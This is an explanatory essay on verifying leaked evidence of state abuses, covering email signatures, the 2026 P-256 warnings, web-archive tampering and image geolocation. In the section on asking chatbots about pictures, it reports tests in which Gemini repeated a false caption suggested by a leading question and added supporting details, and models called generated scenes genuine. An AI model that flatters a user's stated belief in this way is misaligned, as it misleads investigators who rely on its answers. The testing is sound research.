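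The signed message was a reply by the campaign's communications director, with Brazile's email quoted underneath. The signature showed that the campaign's server had sent the reply with those words in it, but not that Brazile had written them, since anyone can edit quoted text before replying. Brazile removed that doubt the following year when she acknowledged that sending the emails had been a mistake.

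A DKIM signature identifies only the domain, so a colleague or intruder using the minister's account would get the same signature. It can't show which emails the leaker held back or whether the contents are true. A ministry that controls its own server could also sign an invented email with an old date.

Many emails in a cache will fail a signature check or have no signature. In 2022 the Washington Post asked two experts to examine a copy of a hard drive said to come from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of then-President Joe Biden. The copy held almost 129,000 emails, and the experts could verify about 22,000 at most. The others may still be genuine, because careless copying can break a signature and some servers never sign emails. Messages that stay inside one ministry's system may also have no signatures.

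Some cryptographers think DKIM signatures should not remain proof of an email's origin after it is delivered. In 2020 Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University asked Google to replace its signing keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then produce a valid signature on an invented old email, so a signature on a stolen message would no longer prove that the message was authentic. Spam filters would work as before because they need the signature only during delivery. Green argues that email users never agreed to give thieves and blackmailers lasting proof of what they wrote.

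That is a good argument for protecting private citizens, but investigators would lose one of the few proofs that a government creates against its own interest. A government can also publish the old keys for its own domain whenever it likes, without Google's help. Investigators can partly protect themselves by getting a trusted timestamp for the raw emails before the key becomes public, which shows that the signatures already existed when outsiders could not have forged them. They can't do this for a cache that surfaces only after the key is out.

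### The cryptography warnings of late 2026

All these signatures depend on a private key being too computationally difficult to derive from its public key. Two announcements within three days raised doubts about that, and early coverage sometimes confused the two.

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards meant to replace today's signatures. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes that carrying out the attack would take a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Content credentials and DKIM have relied on older mathematics, so the attack does not affect their past signatures.

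On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the warning to Anthropic's publication. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the next day that the two were separate. Its chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid but said there was no immediate threat, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The officer declined to name the algorithms.

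P-256, a widely used type of signature key based on elliptic curves, is the main suspected weakness. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of key, including P-256 by implication, but still accepted larger elliptic curves and RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives. Google then announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would reject websites whose certificate authorities use P-256 keys. The announcement makes Valsorda's inference more likely, but Google gave no technical reason and may simply be following the NSA, as Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome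 to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*.

There is less reason to worry about RSA. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, told people in a post to assume that the problem covered RSA as well as elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Bellovin takes the agency's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

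For old evidence, the consequences depend on which method someone used:

- **Hashes** are unaffected. The NSA's list contains no hash functions, and SHA-256 relies on neither factoring nor elliptic curves.
- **DKIM signatures** almost always use RSA, so the suspected weakness does not reach them. Some older keys are short enough that a rich attacker might break them anyway, but cryptographers knew that before December.
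- **Content credentials** may be affected, because the standard permits P-256 and similar curves as well as RSA. If the attack works, a forger could compute a camera's private key, or a certificate authority's, and sign new fakes with it.
- **Trusted timestamps** depend on the key of whoever issued them. One signed with RSA is as sound as before, while one signed with P-256 is open to the same doubt. A hash already published in Bitcoin's ledger keeps its date, because the order of the ledger's blocks depends on hashes.

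If P-256 were broken, a forger could make a fake photograph in 2027 and date it 2024, and the signature alone would no longer distinguish it from one that a camera really signed in 2024. A sound timestamp from before the break still would. Anyone holding material signed with P-256 should therefore get a new timestamp soon, from an issuer with a stronger key, covering the file, its signature and any old timestamp. If issued by the end of 2026, the new timestamp would show that the whole package existed by then, though it couldn't rule out a forgery made earlier.

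The keys of certificate authorities are the most urgent to replace. Hurst (2026) explains in *Where else does P-256 live?* that keys are more worth attacking if they sign for more and last longer. Keys inside devices are harder to replace. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that most security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and one size of RSA key. Some cameras may have similar limits.

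Nobody has publicly demonstrated a forged P-256 signature. Experts told Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). A court has no reason yet to reject an old signature because of the government's encryption warnings.

The risk to sources may be greater than the risk to documents. The same family of curves has protected much of the world's internet traffic, and Valsorda warns that attackers may be able to decrypt recorded connections much sooner than people expected. A security service that stored a leaker's encrypted traffic years ago might one day read it and learn who sent the files.

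## The case for independent copies in web archives

Most leaked records have no signature to check, but investigators can compare them with what the same government published. Supporters of web archives think this published material is the best evidence to check a leak against. Suppose a county posted a tender for a camp's watchtowers in 2017, and a library in another country copied it that week. Nobody can now change that copy to match a leak that surfaced in 2022. The library also had no stake in the dispute, and no generative model in 2017 could have written a convincing tender.

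Governments publish a lot about things they also keep secret, because officials have to buy cement, hire guards and report their spending. Much of this material later disappears, which isn't suspicious in itself because most web pages do. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a study of 27.3 million web addresses saved since 1996, which found that about 65% were dead in 2023. Investigators can therefore often compare a leaked document with published records only if somebody saved a copy of those records.

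### How an archive saves a page and shows it again

Archives collect pages with a crawler, a program that requests them much as a browser does. When the crawler requests the tender from the county's server, the server returns a status code (200 if the page exists, 404 if it doesn't), some technical headers and the page itself. The crawler writes all of this to a file, usually in a standard format called WARC, along with the requested address and the time. Many crawlers also record the server's IP address and a hash of the content. The crawler then requests the page's images, style sheets and scripts, and saves each as a separate record with its own time.

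When someone opens the copy years later, the archive reassembles these pieces. It rewrites the page's links so that the browser fetches the saved images instead of the live ones. If it has no image from the right date, it typically supplies the one closest in date, so a visitor to a page from 2017 may see a photograph from 2019. Such mismatches are common. A 2015 paper on the problem by Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel is titled *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*.

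Replay also makes hashing harder. Nelson and Weigle, computer scientists at Old Dominion University, and colleagues replayed 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days, hashing each page and its embedded files every time. About 88% of the pages produced more than one hash, which can happen without tampering. Investigators should therefore hash the stored WARC file, not the replayed page. They should also get a trusted timestamp for that hash from someone other than the archive, because an archive's staff could alter a page and recompute any hash stored with it. They still have to trust the archive for the date of the capture.

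Even a perfect capture shows only what a server sent to a crawler. The contents may be false, or a hacker may have put them there. A forger could also build a fake ministry website and ask an archive to save it, so an examiner has to check that the address belonged to the ministry.

### A report that disappeared from the web

In December 2019, a study of how officials in Xinjiang move Uyghurs into jobs elsewhere appeared online. Academics at Nankai University in Tianjin had written it after fieldwork in 2018, and it had circulated among senior officials. According to the BBC's *'If the others go I'll go'*, it was made public inadvertently. The study describes the transfers as a way to "influence, meld and assimilate" Uyghurs, and says that moving people away reduced the density of the Uyghur population. Asiye Abdulaheb, the exile who had leaked the China Cables, spotted the study, and Zenz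 archived a copy before it disappeared in mid-2020, a disappearance Business Insider noted. Zenz published an analysis of it in *Coercive Labor and Forced Displacement* (2021).

China's foreign ministry told the BBC that the report gave only its author's personal view and that much of it was wrong, whereas the government had called the China Cables a fabrication. One reply isn't enough to show that the archived copy explains the different response, but a government can more easily deny a document that only a leaker has seen than one that a Chinese university put on the web. The copy also made Abdulaheb's credibility less important, because she had only pointed to a public page rather than passing on a leaked document.

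The Xinjiang Papers, a leaked set of classified speeches and documents, later touched on the same subject. The New York Times disclosed part of the set in November 2019, and the full set appeared two years later. In one of the speeches, from 2014, Xi Jinping called the proportions of the population a foundation of lasting stability, which fits the Nankai academics' interest in population density. The Times had its papers before the Nankai Report went online, so if its copy included that passage, a forger could not have borrowed the idea from the report. Still, the match is loose, since two documents can share a policy concern without either confirming the other.

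Tenders provide closer matches. Before the China Cables came out, Zenz recounts, researchers had pieced together the camps' security features from government websites, procurement bids and satellite images. The leaked telegram on running the camps then described similar security in the government's own internal language. For the Xinjiang Police Files, which were hacked and published in 2022, Zenz compared camp locations with construction bids. Bids are useful because they tie a named facility to a place and a date, and because the officials who wrote them were trying to attract builders and weren't thinking about a future leak.

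Such material becomes harder to collect once a government notices researchers using it. In October 2019 the authorities in Xinjiang ordered a clean-up of local data, especially records of people's "detention status".

### Changing an archived page from outside

People have more reason to tamper with archived pages once lawyers and journalists rely on them. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed in *Rewriting History* (2017) that an outsider could change what people saw in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection, without breaking into it. They found that a 2011 copy of the Reuters home page still loaded content from a web domain that no longer had an owner. They bought the domain and used it to replace a news story in the copy with an absurd one, which anyone opening the page would have seen. They took a screenshot and then switched the change off. The stored file stayed the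 same throughout, because the false story entered only during replay, when the old page loaded content from the live web.

They measured how common such weaknesses were with a browser program that opened archived pages and logged every request the pages made. Lerner's dissertation reports at least one weakness in 73% of 2,692 sites that had ranked among the 500 most popular in some year, and in 80% of 7,000 sites sampled from the top million. The most serious kind, which let an attacker control the whole page after the archive had saved it, affected 38% of the first group and 65% of the second. These figures overstate the practical danger, because only the owner of a particular domain could exploit each weakness.

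Lerner and colleagues also checked 840 archived addresses found in 991 American legal documents. Someone could have tampered with 57 of them after they were archived, and taken complete control of 37. The researchers had no reason to think anyone had. The Internet Archive responded by telling browsers to block live material inside archived pages and showing visitors the date of each part of a page.

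Archives remained vulnerable after these fixes. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) considered a more worrying attacker for state records, the publisher of the page. The researchers built their own websites and had each of eight archives save at least 195 pages from them. At seven of the eight, including the Wayback Machine, they could still change how a saved page looked long afterwards. They could also make all eight save a copy that differed from what ordinary visitors had seen. Perma.cc, an archive run by Harvard's library, has since released patches, and the Internet Archive discussed possible defences with the researchers.

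A ministry could use the same methods to take back something it had published, but only if it prepared the page before an archive saved it. A county office advertising for builders in 2017 had little reason to do that. The danger is greater for pages that governments publish now, knowing that investigators will save them. An expert can search the stored file for signs of preparation, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that even experts might struggle to find them.

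### The archive.today affair

Only archive.today, which removes a page's working code and keeps its final appearance, resisted later changes in those tests. Investigators also liked it for other reasons, such as its ability to save social media posts. In 2023 researchers at the University of Amsterdam studied fact-checks about the war in Ukraine and found that 44% of the archived links went to archive.today, compared with 29% to the Wayback Machine. But nobody outside archive.today knows for certain who runs it.

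In January 2026, archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to flood a blog with requests. The blog's author, Jani Patokallio, had written about the site's ownership. Patokallio published the code that sent the requests in Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday*. In February, editors of the English Wikipedia, which had almost 700,000 links to archive.today, started debating whether to keep them.

On 18 February, evidence emerged that the archive's pages had changed. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reported that someone had replaced an alias of the site's operator with Patokallio's name. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* reported that the changes affected saved copies of a third person's blog post. A commenter on Hacker News described the replacement as temporary and linked to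 copies of the altered pages at Megalodon, a Japanese archive. The commenter also linked to saved social media pages where the name of the logged-in account had become Patokallio's.

Anyone can open the Megalodon copies, and Wikipedia's editors examined the alterations themselves, so the evidence is not limited to a forum comment, which would be weak alone. The operator very likely made the changes, having controlled the pages and already been attacking the blog. Without a second archive, there might have been little left to examine once the original text was restored.

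The editors decided on 20 February to stop using archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually block new ones. The French Wikipedia blocked the site too, but an administrator declined to block it across all Wikimedia projects without a wider discussion. Some editors objected that many pages survive only at archive.today. One pointed out that the known changes came from a single unusual feud, and that the debate had closed about seven hours after the report of tampering. Mitchsavl answered that an operator willing to edit pages in a feud could also edit large parts of the archive.

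For evidence of atrocities, the second view is more persuasive. A defence lawyer needs only one proven alteration to cast doubt on everything else in the archive, and the archive has no known operator who could testify. An investigator can still use an archive.today copy as a lead, or as evidence if another archive has the same page or someone timestamped a hash of it before the affair.

### Threats to the Internet Archive

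The Internet Archive has a named operator and a long public record, but so many people depend on it that its failures affect a great many people. In October 2024 attackers stole a database with login details for 31 million accounts and defaced the site's front page. Other attackers had flooded the site with traffic, and the Wayback Machine was offline for days. Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, said that the stored data had not been corrupted. Few outsiders could check this because few had hashes of the stored files.

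Publishers are also blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) cites a Nieman Lab analysis that found more than 340 American local news sites limiting the archive's access. The New York Times and the Guardian had already done so. They fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the archive to train models. Investigators use dated news reports to work out when a name or a document first became public, and therefore when a forger could have known about it. Gaps in the news archive will make that harder, although the blocks don't remove any ministry's tenders.

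### Who controls the copy, and what courts accept

Some investigators avoid these problems by archiving pages themselves. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material, offers a free program called Auto Archiver that saves pages or videos from a list of web addresses, computes hashes and can request trusted timestamps. Investigators then have a copy that no publisher or archive can take away, but they also become responsible for safeguarding their own evidence.

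| Archive | Who controls the copy | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | The Internet Archive, an American non-profit, which may remove pages at an owner's request | Anyone can view public copies, and staff can explain the system to a court |
| archive.today | An unknown operator | Anyone can view the copies, but the site keeps no WARC files and no known person can vouch for them |
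| Perma.cc | Harvard's Library Innovation Lab | Anyone can view a public copy and download the stored file |
| Investigators' own tools | The investigators | Only people to whom the investigators give the file |

American courts have often accepted pages from the Wayback Machine when someone explained how the archive works. In the hacking trial of Fabio Gasperini, the Internet Archive's office manager described the process and compared the prosecution's screenshots with the archive's own copies. A federal appeals court approved this in 2018. In 2022 another appeals court ruled that a judge had wrongly accepted an archived page as beyond reasonable dispute without such testimony. The Internet Archive supplies a standard affidavit. The affidavit can confirm what the archive holds, but it can't rule out the replay problems that Lerner and Kirchner found, so a careful lawyer would also ask an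 expert to examine the stored file.

The safest practice is to save a page in two archives with different owners and keep a timestamped WARC file as well. Someone who wanted to change the page unnoticed would then have to alter three copies and defeat the timestamp.

### What an old copy is worth now

Generative models have made old copies more valuable as evidence. A government can suggest that a chatbot wrote a tender first seen in 2026, but it can't plausibly say that about one an archive captured in 2017. This depends on the capture date being right, and an archive operator who can edit a page can presumably backdate it too. An old copy is therefore much stronger evidence if a second archive also has it, or if someone timestamped its hash before capable models appeared.

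However, an old copy protects only the archived page. A forger can read the same archive and write a "leaked" order that names the right camp, contractor and dates. Zenz reports that spreadsheets in the Xinjiang Police Files list about 286,000 people in Konasheher county, close to the official statistical yearbook's figure of about 284,000 for 2018. The agreement is reassuring, but a forger could have looked up the total in a few minutes, and a model with web access can look up thousands of such details.

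Contradictions are often more informative than matches. If a leaked order describes a camp as full in March, but an archived tender shows the county still looking for a builder in June, the order may be false or the tender may be for an extension, which gives the investigator something specific to check.

A match between a leak and an archived page is most convincing if the forger could not have looked up the matching detail. Suppose an investigator receives a leaked budget in January and gets a trusted timestamp for it that day. In June the ministry publishes a spending report containing the same odd figure, and an archive saves it. A forger would have had to predict that figure five months in advance. This makes the June report better evidence for testing the leak than a page from 2017, even though models could already write spending reports when the ministry published it.

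The method works best while the ministry doesn't know about the leak. Once it does, officials can withhold the spending report or publish different figures to make the leaked budget look false. Journalists often study a cache for months before publishing. If they timestamp the files on arrival and archive the government's websites during those months, they can collect matches that neither a forger nor the ministry had a chance to arrange.

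## The case for checking images against the physical world

Saved web pages help investigators check leaked records that repeat something a government once published. Investigators can test a leaked photograph or video more directly by comparing it with the place it shows. A prison and the hills behind it are also harder for a government to change than a tender on a ministry's website.

Open-source investigators compare an image with maps, satellite pictures, weather reports and other people's footage of the same event. They publish each step so that readers can repeat the work instead of trusting the investigator or the leaker. Bellingcat helped popularize the approach with its research on Russia's part in the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, as Fiorella recounts in *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*.

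### The Berkeley Protocol

The standard manual is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2020. It divides an investigation into six stages.

Suppose an investigator wants footage of a village that an army shelled. The investigator begins with online inquiry, searching for the village's name in every relevant language and script, monitoring accounts that post from the area, and recording the search terms. Next comes a preliminary assessment of whether a video is relevant and believable enough to collect, and whether the platform is likely to delete it soon. The investigator then collects the video, saving it with its web address, the page's source code, a full-page capture and a hash. To preserve it, the investigator keeps one copy untouched, works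 on others and documents who handles them. After verifying the video, the investigator analyzes it, for example by mapping the shelling against other incidents to look for a pattern. The investigator often returns to the first stage after new findings.

The Protocol splits verification into three kinds of test. In source analysis, the investigator studies the person or account behind the video, including what else they have posted, whether they seem to be in the country and what they might gain. Technical analysis covers the file, especially its metadata and any signs that someone altered it. In content analysis, the investigator compares what the video shows with facts that anyone can check, such as the weather that day, the rank of a named officer or the position of a building. The results should agree, so a video with the right terrain is still doubtful if the person who claims to have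 filmed it was posting from another continent that afternoon.

The Protocol predates the video generators now in common use, and its publishers have not announced a revised edition. In its *Call for Feedback*, UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center asks users where the Protocol falls short and where they most need guidance on AI, to inform "future guidance". One clear weakness is that the technical tests mainly check whether someone has altered a file, and a video that a model generated from scratch may contain no alterations.

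### Finding the place and the time

Geolocation means finding where someone took an image by matching what it shows to a known place. An investigator lists fixed features, such as a minaret, a bend in the road and a ridge line, then looks for a place that has all of them in the same arrangement. The way these features line up in the image also shows roughly where the camera was.

Dating an image often depends on shadows. The length of a shadow on level ground is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. At midday in Tehran that angle is about 78 degrees in mid-June and 33 degrees in mid-January. A two-metre post therefore casts a midday shadow of about 45 centimetres in June and about three metres in January.

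A very short shadow rules out January, but a long one could be from a winter midday or a June evening. The shadow's direction can help tell these apart if the investigator knows which way the camera faced. Some doubt about the date always remains, because the sun follows almost the same path in late November as in mid-January. Investigators narrow the date further with weather reports, shop signs, building work and plants.

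### The gate at Evin

On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin, a Tehran prison where Iran holds many political prisoners. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted a six-second black-and-white clip on X that appeared to show a security camera's view of the entrance gate exploding. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used or referred to the clip in their reports.

The clip came with a claimed location, so checkers had to test that location rather than search for one. Taouk and Hair (2025), reporters at the Australian broadcaster ABC, confirmed it by finding the gate on Google Street View, where it looked much the same as in the clip.

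DW's *Fact check* (2025) pointed out that the shrubs beside the gate were bare, although it was June. Summer photographs of the prison showed thick foliage, as did pictures that Iranian news agencies took after the bombing. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, found a 2023 photograph of the gate that matched the opening frame down to the missing tiles and the branches. The matching tiles alone would mean little, since damage can go unrepaired for two years, but shrubs don't keep the same bare branches into a second summer.

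Digital forensics specialist Hany Farid thought someone had probably made the clip by giving the photograph to an image-to-video generator, which animates still pictures. The clip was too compressed for his company's forensic tools to settle the question, so the main evidence against it came from comparing photographs.

Other footage confirmed the bombing. Taouk and Hair describe a video, apparently filmed from north of the prison, that shows smoke over the back of the complex. WITNESS had also received a video of the smoke from a contact in Tehran.

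The geolocation established that the clip depicted the gate of a prison that Israel bombed that day, but not that a camera had filmed the explosion. This mattered because, as Alimardani and Gregory (2025) write in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, the clip showed a clean strike on a gate, whereas the bombs killed prisoners, visiting relatives and people who lived nearby.

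The clip's timing also matched the strikes. The AI Incident Database, summarising research by the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, puts the strikes between 11:17 and 12:18 and the first post of the clip at about 12:05. Many fakes fail a check on timing. One supposed video of American strikes on Iran that month, which DW also examined, had been online for days before the operation. Whoever made the Evin clip either did so within an hour of the first strike or knew about the strikes in advance. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the network behind the clip was most likely run by an Israeli government body or a contractor working closely with one.

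### When the place is right and the footage may not be

For years investigators treated a successful geolocation as a sign that footage was probably real. Three WITNESS staff members argue that this no longer follows in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*. (OSINT is open-source intelligence.) A correct location makes it plausible that an event happened there, they write, but a forger can use a real skyline to make a fake look credible.

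They concede that models still struggled to reproduce a real place well enough to survive a rigorous check, but they expect this to change. Tampering with real footage is already much easier. Someone can add a crowd, remove a vehicle or change the weather while leaving every building in place, and geolocation will still correctly identify where the video was filmed, even though the scene it shows is false.

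The main example is footage of a double strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish, a neighbourhood in northern Tehran, on 15 June 2025. It shows a six-storey building being hit, then a second explosion that throws cars into the air. Nobody disputes that the strikes happened. Iran reported that 18 people were killed.

Open-source investigators matched the buildings to the street, and one worked out the coordinates of both explosions. Iran International, a broadcaster run by exiles, reported that the BBC and the Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh had judged the video genuine after comparing it with other images of the area. Alimardani and Gregory were more cautious, saying that the BBC's checkers and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery.

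Specialists in AI detection were more suspicious. Some of their tools found evidence of generated content. The specialists also noticed blurring around parts of the picture, which can be a sign of in-painting, where a model fills in a selected area. They thought the blast moved the motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally.

The evidence of tampering is weak. The video is a recording of a screen playing security footage, which could explain some of the blurring. *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) reports that the detection systems came with warnings that they relied on human faces, which are scarce in a distant street scene. It also cites research by Sarah Barrington and Farid, who found that even strong forensic systems struggled to tell real explosions from generated ones.

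But the geolocation doesn't show that the video is unaltered, because a forger who edited a real recording would have left the street alone. The timing weakens the match further. WITNESS's accounts date the video's circulation to 15 June, the day of the strike, but The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) reports that state television aired the footage on 3 July. By then, pictures of the damage had been public for more than two weeks, so anyone altering the video could have made it agree with them.

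The simpler explanation is that the video is a poor copy of a real recording. The best way to test this would be to examine the original file from the security camera. Iran presented the footage as proof of a war crime, so a court might want to know how many people and cars were in the road when the second explosion came, and in-painting can change those details.

### Asking a chatbot where a picture was taken

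Many investigators now use chatbots to speed up this work, and WITNESS's staff tested them on generated scenes. The staff made a grainy night-time video labelled "CCTV – Gaza Border". ChatGPT suggested two real border crossings, Erez and Kerem Shalom, as possible locations and did not flag that the whole scene was artificial. ChatGPT and Gemini both called a generated picture of Times Square genuine and described its landmarks.

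The picture did resemble Times Square, so the models' answer was correct in that sense. Their error was to treat the resemblance as proof that someone had taken a photograph there. WITNESS warns human investigators about the same mistake.

Small changes to real pictures also misled the models. When the testers added snow and fog to a photograph of the Sahara, several models gave wrong or inconsistent locations, including Mongolia. The testers then added an Arabic sign to a picture of rescuers after the 2024 floods in Spain and changed some of the uniforms. Gemini placed the edited scene in Morocco, after the earthquake of September 2023.

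Dates were no easier to check. A fire destroyed a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, in July 2025. The testers edited a photograph of the ruin to make the building look intact and added a timestamp of 15 October 2025. Gemini's answer was that the shadows and street activity fitted the time shown. Its answers mentioned the fire only when someone asked whether the picture showed the building's current state.

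The wording of a question could also change the result. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the testers asked neutrally. When they said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini's answer repeated the false claim and added supporting details. An investigator who already believes a caption is likely to ask a similarly leading question.

These are single examples, mostly from late 2025, and don't give an error rate. The testers got better answers to one question when they repeated it later, and newer models may avoid many of these mistakes. Repeatability is a harder problem, because if two people can get different locations from the same picture, others can't check either answer by repeating the query. A chatbot's suggestion is a useful lead if the investigator then finds the building on a map.

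### Satellite pictures, real and fake

Satellite images are especially valuable when a government keeps investigators out. During the June 2025 war, European public broadcasters relied heavily on geolocation because internet access in Iran was limited. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes its journalists matching Israeli military videos to Google Earth and satellite images. BBC Verify later combined satellite images with videos and expert analysis to study the strikes near a school in Minab, according to The Annapurna Express' *US missile hit military base near Iran school, video analysis shows*.

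Aerial views can expose a false scene. A video from June 2025 seemed to show ruined towers in Tel Aviv, one of them resembling a real government building. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) compared the video with Google Maps and Google Earth and found that the lettering at the top of that tower was wrong.

The satellite picture may itself be fake. Researchers led by the University of Washington showed early on that generative models could fabricate such images. When anlen and Wojciak warn about the danger, they use a hypothetical example of a false picture suggesting that an evacuation route is still open. The fakes they document are mainly photographs and videos of disasters, such as an AI-made picture of a collapsed bridge that led a British rail company to cancel trains in 2025, so it is hard to say how often fake satellite pictures already mislead investigators.

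Detection software may not help much. According to anlen and Wojciak, the University of Washington team's proposed method could spot large changes to a landscape but was unsuited to small edits of real images. A government that wanted to hide a burial site would need only a small edit.

Comparison is more promising. An investigator can ask the company named on the picture whether it sold that image, look for another company's picture of the same place from the same day, and search for an older image that the forger might have used. If every parked car is exactly where it was in a picture from last year, the new picture is suspect for the same reason as the Evin clip. But a few companies hold most of the recent high-resolution images, and anlen and Wojciak point out that these companies can restrict access to them. If they did, investigators would lose their best means of exposing a fake.

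### What investigators now ask for

In a November 2025 talk, Fiorella argued that reverse image search, geolocation and dating from visual clues still work but now take longer. Investigators increasingly spend hours on generated material that they can't verify. Fiorella's rule is that nobody should treat unverifiable media as evidence. The rule is sensible, but it will also exclude some genuine footage from closed countries.

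Footage from several independent viewpoints is probably the best protection, though ten accounts sharing one file count as only one viewpoint. If two people film an explosion from opposite sides, the smoke should drift in a consistent direction and the blasts should come in the same order. A forger can try to generate both views, but would find it much harder to match unpublished footage held by a third person.

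Investigators also want the original file and contact with whoever filmed it. They can ask that person what stood to the left of the camera, or request the clips recorded just before and after. WITNESS could do this with its Evin video because it was already in touch with the man who sent it. His view of the war as a whole was less reliable. Days earlier, he had assured the group that Israel had nothing to do with him, although Israeli strikes had just killed a young poet and her family in his neighbourhood. He spent the intervening days under an internet blackout, with little but state news.

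Investigators have the most trouble contacting witnesses when they most need to. The blackout cut off much of Iran from 18 June, and a message from a foreign investigator can put a witness in danger. The person who filmed a leaked prison video may work for the security service.

WITNESS's staff also want people with local knowledge to lead investigations. Someone who passes Evin in summer would notice bare shrubs at once. Taouk and Hair thought it odd that the clip had the English label "CAMERA 07" in a Persian-speaking country. A person who installs security cameras in Tehran could say whether such labels are unusual there.

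Publishing the method can bring in people who have more information, as Malachy Browne of the New York Times explains in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times's Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*. It also teaches forgers what to avoid, so after Evin, anyone animating an old photograph knows to choose one from the right season. Investigators can keep a few checks private until they publish, but hiding them permanently would mean giving up the openness that makes their work persuasive.

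### A document that shows no place

A leaked order is usually a page of text, with no skyline to compare against a real place. If someone photographed it on a desk, the surroundings might help identify the office, but a careful leaker will crop them out.

Investigators can still test the claims in the text, and the Protocol's content analysis covers documents as well as pictures. Suppose a leaked order dated 3 May tells a battalion to leave its barracks and set up a checkpoint at a bridge. Satellite pictures from 2 May and 6 May might show whether the vehicles left and whether barriers appeared on the road. If the barracks had been empty since March, investigators would have reason to doubt the order.

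A match would be less informative, because it would show that the battalion moved but not that this document caused it to move or that the named general signed it. WITNESS's distinction between an event and the footage of it matters more here, because investigators usually want an order as evidence of who was responsible. A forger could also look at the satellite pictures first and write the order to fit them.

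As with archived pages, a match is the strongest evidence when a forger could not have looked up the matching detail. If a leaked register gives the locations of unmarked graves, and a forensic team later finds bodies there with the prisoner numbers it lists, it is no longer plausible that someone forged the register from public sources. But the team needs access to the site, and the government that dug the graves is unlikely to grant it.

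Leaks that combine documents with photographs, as the Xinjiang Police Files do, give investigators more to check than documents alone. An investigator may be able to geolocate a photograph of a camp and compare the building with the one a memo describes. A match would support the photograph more than the memo, since a forger could have written a false memo to accompany a real picture.

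## The case that false denial does more harm than forgery

An investigator can match a photograph to satellite pictures and still fail to convince people who have decided it is fake. Some researchers therefore think false denials are more dangerous than forgeries. If they are right, better authentication will help only when the people who need convincing accept the results.

### How warnings about fakes help liars

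The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" and set out the argument in *Deep Fakes* (2019). Suppose a genuine video shows a general ordering an attack on a village. Before people had heard of deepfakes, a general who called the video fake would have had to explain how anyone could have made it. Audiences now know that software can copy a face and a voice, so the general no longer has to explain. The dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about fakes. Chesney and Citron also expect bias to help the general, because people tend to ignore information that contradicts their beliefs and deepfakes give them an excuse to do so.

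*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the argument as a probability. Suppose a reader thinks that 10 of every 100 recordings of officials are fake, and knows nothing else about a particular one. If an official says it is fake, the reader should give that denial a 10% chance of being true. If news about deepfakes raises the reader's estimate to 40 fakes in 100, the chance rises to 40%, although the recording is the same.

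Digital signatures can make it easier to falsely deny recordings that lack them. Suppose there are 90 authentic recordings and 10 fakes, and 80 of the authentic ones now carry valid content credentials. Officials can no longer plausibly deny those 80. But the unsigned recordings are now 10 authentic ones and 10 fakes, so the chance that any one of them is fake has risen from 10% to 50%, which makes denying it more plausible. A leaked record will usually be unsigned, and many readers will not know that genuine leaks normally lack signatures.

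*Data Governance* also cites research on fake news from 2017, which found that fabricated stories mostly reached people who already agreed with them and changed few minds. If that is still true, the main harm from fakes is that they give people an excuse to disbelieve real evidence. But the research concerned voters, and a forged order could do far more damage in a trial than in an election.

### Five experiments with American adults

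The best evidence that false denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal over an offensive remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In two experiments, some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds while others read a text based on its transcript. The other three used only text.

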